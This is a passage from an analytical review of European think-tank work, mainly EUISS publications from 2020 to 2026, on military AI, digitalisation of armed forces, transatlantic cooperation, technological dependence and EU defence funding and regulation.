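A late start helps only if a country then moves quickly, and the rest of her Brief gives little reason to expect that. She wrote that digital technology spread slowly in Europe and that AI was mostly a niche market for European companies. Several NATO allies still had Soviet-era equipment, and allies on both sides of the Atlantic used a mix of old and new systems that produced fragmented data. Few PESCO projects concerned AI, and those had no deadline. An army with little old software may also have little digital infrastructure of any kind, and would then have to build data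 stores and networks before it could use AI well.

A year later, in a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Soare (2021) found that Europe had made significant progress on AI strategies, including in defence, but that significant challenges remained. Carrying out strategies is harder than writing them, and as of May 2025 the EU Military Committee had still set no dates for the three phases of its AI roadmap.

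Better evidence for leapfrogging comes from outside the EU. According to Ondrej Ditrych's chapter in the volume by Spatafora and colleagues, Ukraine raised the output of its defence industry from $1 billion in 2022 to $35 billion in 2025, by which time it met nearly all its own battlefield needs for drones. But it did this during an invasion, and these figures don't measure progress in AI. Scazzieri sees promise in European firms such as Helsing, which works on drones and AI, but says the overall move away from American equipment is slow.

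### Two recommendations

Soare ended by calling for a European strategy for military innovation, including AI, backed by political will, steady funding and broader cooperation on research. Soare also called for the transatlantic partners to take a common approach to governing AI, with interoperability metrics, standards and ethical principles.

Soare was right to ask for metrics, because governments can call almost anything interoperable. A useful metric might be how many minutes it takes for target data from an American drone to reach an Estonian battery in a form its software can use. Her advice is more specific than Fiott and Lindstrom's in 2018, but she did not propose a particular measure or say which EU or NATO body should collect it.

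Europeans could write an innovation strategy by themselves, but common governance needs American agreement, and Soare explained why that would be hard to get. Europeans, perhaps apart from the French, thought of AI primarily in terms of economic competitiveness. They also increasingly saw dependence on foreign technology as a threat to their sovereignty, and were less inclined than Washington to call China a threat. The NATO Defense College Foundation's *AI and the Transatlantic Challenge*, which cites Soare, gives a similar list but states that Europeans see AI "exclusively" in economic terms. Soare's "primarily" was safer, because five European governments had circulated a paper on AI in defence the year before.

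The disagreement over China had changed by 2025. According to Tim Rühlig's chapter in *Low trust*, Europeans were surprised that Donald Trump was not more hawkish towards Beijing, while Washington did not believe that Europeans took threats from China seriously.

### Is cooperation still a necessity?

Soare called cooperation with the United States on digital modernisation "a strategic necessity for Europe". This could mean that Europe cannot manage without American help, or that it can count on that help on acceptable terms. Her policy advice depends on both being true, but the institute's later work supports only the first.

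That support is strong. Scazzieri writes that American forces are the backbone of NATO and that European militaries lack many key capabilities, such as intelligence and command and control. These are also areas where Soare expected AI to matter a great deal. He thinks Europeans will need "the better part of a decade" to take over responsibility for conventional deterrence. About half of the EU's arms imports come from the United States, and countries that already fly the F-35 cannot afford to change. (The institute returned to these gaps in Everts and Scazzieri (2026), *Defending Europe, deterring Russia*.)

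In March 2025 the United States halted military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. This complicates the case for closer digital integration, since an army that builds its targeting around American data loses more when Washington cuts the data off. Soare had worried about dependence mainly because it might drag Europeans into an American war. She gave less attention to the possibility that the Americans would withhold what Europeans had come to rely on.

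More recent papers from the institute recommend cooperation with a fallback. *Navigating under low trust* (Everts and Spatafora, 2025) advises Europeans to work with Washington where interests align while building "the capacity to act without America", with intelligence among the priorities. *Reining in the US 'tech-industrial complex'* (Bômont, 2025) applies much the same reasoning to digital technology. It supports continued cooperation on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, provided that the EU strengthens its own capabilities and obtains guarantees that Washington will not use Europe's digital dependence against it.

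Such guarantees may be hard to get. In August 2025, Bômont notes, the EU committed to buying at least $40 billion of American AI chips and agreed to align its technology security requirements with those of the United States. Four days later, Trump threatened further sanctions on any state that regulated American technology companies. Common rules look just as difficult, since Vice-President JD Vance refused to endorse the joint declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. However, Bômont thought the American AI plan published that July showed some willingness to take part in multilateral talks.

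By September 2026 relations had survived worse crises. When Trump pressed his claim to Greenland, European countries sent troops there and the EU threatened to retaliate against €93 billion of American imports. The White House backed down, which Spatafora attributes partly to these measures and partly to low support for annexation among Americans. He advised Europeans to expect at least two more years of repeated confrontation, and largely kept this view after the Democrats won the November midterms. In the EUISS's *After the midterms* (2026), he wrote that Democrats had pledged to oppose troop withdrawals from Europe but that Congress had limited means of constraining Trump's foreign policy.

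Outside studies reach similar conclusions. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara, 2026), published by the Atlantic Council in Washington and CERRE, a Brussels think tank, lists three barriers to closer cooperation on AI: unpredictable American policy, European positions on China, and Washington's limited room to accommodate European interests. Calcara warns of a drift into "managed interdependence", in which one side has much more leverage than the other. He considers older types of computer chip a more promising field for cooperation than AI because European and American interests are closer there.

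The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and allied defence* returns to the question of the 2019 conference. NATO now prioritises interoperability, while the EU prioritises technological sovereignty. The main risk in the study is "unmanaged decoupling", in which the two build military AI separately until their systems no longer work together. This is a good argument for the common labels, interfaces and certification that participants proposed in 2019, none of which requires much trust in a particular American president.

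Soare's concern with interoperability was mostly about European forces keeping up with American ones. After NATO's Ankara summit in July 2026, Scazzieri and Spatafora urged Europeans to rehearse fighting with less American support, according to the summary on the EUISS's *Transatlantic relations* page. That requires European systems to work together without an American system to connect them, such as a Polish battery with a German radar and a Dutch command post.

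## 2020 to 2026: from digital armed forces to technological dependence

In March 2020, the same month as Soare's Brief, the institute also published *Digitalising defence*, a Brief on what European armed forces could gain from digital technology and what new risks it would bring. Fiott (2020) mentioned AI only in passing, but much of the Brief is about the data, storage, computing power and networks that military AI runs on.

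A program that predicts when a frigate's engine will fail learns from earlier failures, so the navy needs years of maintenance records, in one format, stored where the program can access them. It also needs a connection to the ship and computers to train the program. A navy that keeps its records on paper, or on a different system at each base, may get very little use from the program.

European forces had used computers for payrolls and stores for decades, but found it harder to bring their data together. Fiott wrote that in several countries the branches of the armed forces collected and stored data differently, and that many European militaries shared little or no data with each other. This was partly a struggle for influence, since a service that holds data has power over those that need it. He doubted that AI would settle such rivalries, and warned against using digital technology as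 a "sticking plaster" for political problems.

### Every capability brings a weakness

Fiott borrowed the term "capability/vulnerability paradox" to describe how armed forces become easier to disrupt as they depend more on digital systems. His best example is from 2009, when the Conficker computer worm infected French naval systems and grounded Rafale fighter jets.

Some of the weaknesses he described came from people's habits, and better software would not help much with them. A soldier's smart watch can show a foreign intelligence service where a unit is based, and family photos posted before a deployment can reveal that the unit is about to leave.

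Fiott's longest example, quantum communication, was more speculative. If quantum links make messages nearly impossible to intercept remotely, an enemy may attack the cables and buildings instead. He admitted that such links were probably decades away for most countries. More practically, he proposed that planners work out how European forces would operate with analogue equipment alone if an enemy disabled their digital systems.

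The war in Ukraine has strengthened the case for such tests. *Minding the drone gap* (Andersson and Simon, 2024), the institute's Brief on drone warfare, reported that a technical advantage there lasts only a few weeks before jamming or other electronic warfare counters it. But the paradox is a reason to keep a fallback rather than to avoid AI. An army that stays analogue is safe from the worm, but it will probably see less and react more slowly than its enemy.

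### Counting first, strategy later

Fiott could use figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, for the share of businesses in each country that paid for cloud computing, but nobody had comparable figures for the armed forces. The cost of modernising them was also uncertain. Fiott cited $120–140 billion from the same Munich report that Soare used for a much higher figure.

Most of Fiott's quick recommendations aimed to fill this gap. Governments could add digital indicators to the information they already gave for CARD, without making the results public. PESCO members could report on their digital strategies in the annual plans they already submitted to show how they were meeting its 20 commitments. He saw no need for a new PESCO project or commitment.

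This is the most practical advice in the institute's early work on the subject, because an official could act on much of it by changing a form. Its weakness is that ministries would be reporting on themselves. A ministry asked how many units have access to a shared data store could count a unit whose connection regularly fails. Fiott expected critics to complain about extra paperwork and political naivety, and conceded that they might be right. He answered that Europe would otherwise fall behind technologically. That is a good reason to want the figures, but they could still be unreliable.

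Fiott's longer-term recommendations were more ambitious. He wanted a "common European defence data space", similar to those the Commission was planning for health, energy and seven other fields. The EU already listed the capabilities it lacked, but he thought better foresight also required planners to work continually through scenarios of how each new technology might help European forces and how an enemy might use it against them. He suggested including digitalisation in the Strategic Compass, the EU security and defence strategy then in preparation.

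Fiott called the EU's 2021–27 budget a test of how serious governments were about this. The Commission had asked for €13 billion for the European Defence Fund, and governments settled on nearly €8 billion. National defence budgets have since grown quickly, but Teer and Spatafora (2025) show in *When stars align* that EU countries' spending on defence research and development has not kept up with their spending on equipment.

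### From falling behind to being cut off

Fiott also worried that Europeans would rent too much technology from the Americans, whereas Soare was mainly concerned that they would fall behind. American companies held about 70% of the world cloud market in 2019, and Chinese companies 7%. Fiott warned that in the most extreme case armed forces could lose access to their own information. His worry later became central to the institute's work, and the institute devoted a Chaillot Paper to European sovereignty in July 2021.

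By June 2026 dependence was the main theme of the institute's writing on defence technology. Clotilde Bômont's chapter in the Chaillot Paper edited by Everts and Scazzieri covers what she calls the defence "infostructure", the data stores, networks, software, sensors, command systems and cloud services that let forces work together. AI is one part of it. She describes this digital architecture as "both an enabler of capabilities and a capability in its own right". Fiott and Lindstrom had insisted in 2018 that AI was only an enabler. Bômont's wording suits a modern force better, because losing a command network is as real a loss to an army as losing a tank battalion.

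Much of Europe's infostructure is American. Bômont gives several examples:

- The F-35 fighter needs software updates, mission data and maintenance systems that the United States largely controls.
- Ukraine relied on Starlink, an American satellite network, to stay connected from the first weeks of the full-scale invasion.
- Palantir, an American data analysis company, has government contracts in ten EU countries, including France, Germany and Poland.
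- European forces also buy much of their intelligence on cyber threats from American firms.

Some of these dependencies are much more serious than others. A ministry can replace a supplier of threat reports more easily than a fleet of fighters, and a count of contracts doesn't show how much an army would lose if a particular contract ended. Bômont describes the risk that Washington could withhold updates for the F-35 but cites no case of it doing so. Still, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025, so the risk is hard to dismiss.

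In the same volume, Joris Teer traces the dependence back to raw materials. China dominates the supply of gallium and heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for radars, motors and other military equipment. Teer wants governments to use defence money to start production outside China, and to require defence companies to hold larger stocks of components until that production is running. He argues against trying to rebuild every critical industry in Europe, where rare earth mining is probably more than a decade away. This is sensible, though it leaves Europe relying on partners that include the United States.

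In July 2026 Bômont and Fee-Marie von der Brelie made a similar argument about digital policy in general. They mapped nearly 200 EU digital initiatives and argued that a coherent strategy towards partners abroad could reduce dependence, according to the EUISS summary. Applied to defence, the same reasoning would favour buying from several trusted countries, so that no single government could shut down a system.

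### Twenty-seven separate systems

Besides American control, Bômont describes the problem of European governments buying separate clouds with incompatible interfaces and then paying to connect them. She uses a 2025 survey by RUSI, a British defence think tank, to compare four countries. France has its own programmes for cloud computing and AI, but its preference for French suppliers and standards can make it harder to work with others. Germany has improved its administrative systems but struggles to extend the improvements to operations. Poland is modernising quickly with American technology. Spain has begun to integrate its data but is still behind the leaders.

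The French case shows that sovereignty can mean either national or EU-wide control. A French cloud makes France less dependent on the United States, but if every member state built its own, the EU would have 27 separate clouds, and national forces could barely exchange basic information such as maps. An EU-wide system would avoid this, but each government would have to share control of it with the others.

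Bômont's use of the RUSI survey also suggests that the statistical gap Fiott described remains, at least in public data. Governments may have reported more in confidence, as Fiott proposed.

### "Good enough" and available now

Bômont recommends faster and joint procurement, more growth capital for small technology companies, and closer links between those companies and large defence manufacturers. She also wants projects the EU has already supported to lead more systematically to procurement. Too often, a company wins a research grant, builds a prototype and then finds no army that wants to buy it.

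Her most useful idea for AI is that armed forces should consider "good enough" systems that meet a specific need without aiming for the highest performance, including AI models built for one purpose. For example, a model that only has to recognise twenty types of Russian vehicle could run on a cheap chip inside a drone, and engineers could retrain it when the Russians change their camouflage.

However, "good enough" and "European" can conflict, because the products that armies can buy most quickly are often foreign. Bômont's examples of private technology in the war include Starlink, Palantir and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Andersson and Simon estimated that one Chinese company, DJI, controlled 70–80% of the world market for commercial drones. A ministry that needs a working product within months may therefore become more dependent on foreign suppliers by taking the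 advice. Bômont wants both speed and European alternatives, but doesn't say which should come first when a government can't have both.

Teer and Spatafora propose using Europe's larger defence budgets to build the missing industry by investing in technology with both military and civilian uses. One of their examples is the early American chip industry. Making chips for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer increased Fairchild Semiconductor's revenue fortyfold, and the industry went on to supply computers and mobile phones. Their other examples are China and wartime Ukraine. All three are successes, so they show that public money can start an industry but not how often it fails to. Teer and Spatafora again treat AI as only one technology among several.

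### A subject inside other subjects

The institute seems to have published no successor to its 2018 Brief on AI. None of the 58 titles that the EUISS listed between mid-January and late November 2026 is devoted to military AI. The closest is *Feeding the beast*, a September Brief on the energy that Europe would need to become an AI power. In the early summer of 2025, the EUISS's *Commentary* page had pieces on the EU's digital strategy and on mining but none on military AI. Even the 2024 Brief on drones, which covers loitering munitions, doesn't discuss AI.

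Titles give only a publication's main subject, and Bômont's chapter shows that AI can matter in a paper about something else. It also makes sense to cover AI within other subjects, since armies use it inside drones, networks and command systems. But an author writing about cloud contracts has little reason to ask how often a targeting program makes mistakes or how much time its operator has to stop it. The institute raised questions of human control in its 2018 and 2019 publications but has mostly left them aside in its recent work on defence technology.

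### What EU bodies did

EU governments adopted the Strategic Compass in March 2022. According to Clapp, it stresses defence innovation and the need to strengthen the EU's emerging military technologies, including AI. Fiott had wanted something close to this, although he had equally stressed the weaknesses that new technology creates.

In the same year, the European Defence Agency set up a Hub for EU Defence Innovation, where member states can identify promising ideas and cooperate on them. The European Defence Fund pays for a separate innovation scheme, meant partly to help smaller companies enter the defence market. Teer and Spatafora consider these and the EU's other innovation programmes valuable but too scattered and bureaucratic. They favour a European equivalent of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky research, with the independence to choose its own projects and let some fail.

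Bômont counts €1.7 billion for digital and disruptive projects out of the Fund's nearly €7.3 billion, or a little under a quarter. The €1.7 billion also covers chips, sensors, quantum computing and biotechnology, so spending on AI alone is lower. In the Fund's 2024 round, the Commission awarded close to €1 billion to 62 projects involving more than 600 organisations, according to CMS, a law firm. AI was one of several areas funded, alongside missile defence, drones and military transport.

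None of this shows that the institute influenced policy. Officials were already working on the Strategic Compass and the Fund when Fiott recommended using them. There is better evidence that people in Brussels read the institute's work, though this doesn't show that it changed any budget. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) quoted Andersson and Simon's judgement that drones are no "magic bullet".

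### Money without rules

Lawmakers left military systems out of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, when they adopted it in June 2024. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emerging technologies and the laws of war* describes this as a gap in regulation and governance, and adds that no binding international law on military AI fills it. The laws of war still apply, as the EU Military Committee emphasised in its 2025 advice, but they mainly govern what armed forces may do with a weapon. They give developers much less guidance on how to test software, what records to keep or what error rate is acceptable.

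The AI Act excludes military AI partly because of the division of powers. Santopinto, in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, notes that the EU formally has no competence in this area. In practice, the EU is involved through industrial policy, since the Fund pays companies to develop military AI. The EU can attach conditions to its grants, as it did when it refused to fund lethal autonomous weapons, but those conditions don't apply to systems that governments pay for themselves.

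In advice circulated by the EEAS, the Military Committee warned that banning military AI too early could leave EU forces unable to develop defences against Russian or Chinese systems. It wanted a legal, strategic and operational assessment before any ban. It also proposed defining categories of dual-use AI in export controls, to make it harder for others to turn commercial tools into weapons. Engineers may need to build a drone swarm to learn how to stop one, so the committee's concern about defences is a good reason to allow research, but it doesn't settle which systems armies should be free to use.

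### Clingendael's missing short-term plan

In 2020 Fiott complained that the EU had no strategy for understanding how its armed forces could use new digital technologies or counter an enemy's use of them. *ReArm Europe* (2025), from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, made a narrower complaint about the Commission's rearmament plans. It found no viable short-term strategy for the military use of AI, although the March 2025 white paper on defence had recognised AI's importance.

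The head of Dutch military intelligence had said that Russia could be ready for a conflict with NATO before 2030. Most of the equipment Europeans are ordering may arrive after that. Clingendael therefore recommends using AI to improve the equipment armies already have or will soon receive, and suggests that the European Defence Agency could coordinate the work.

This is a fair criticism of the institute too, since most of Bômont's programme would take years. Her "good enough" systems are an exception and fit Clingendael's plan well. But her chapter shows why upgrading old equipment may be slower than it sounds. An air force can't add its own AI to an F-35 because it doesn't control the software. A tank brigade whose radios and sensors use incompatible formats has to fix those first, a point Fiott's Brief also made. Quick improvements are most likely where a government owns the data and the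 equipment is simple, as in maintenance, image analysis and cheap drones.

Some governments have started there without waiting for an EU strategy. Laura Bruun, a SIPRI researcher, told Euronews (2026) that European armed forces have used AI for logistics, maintenance and personnel work for about ten years. In May 2026 Germany and Ukraine launched "Brave Germany", a programme that will include about 5,000 medium-range strike drones with AI.
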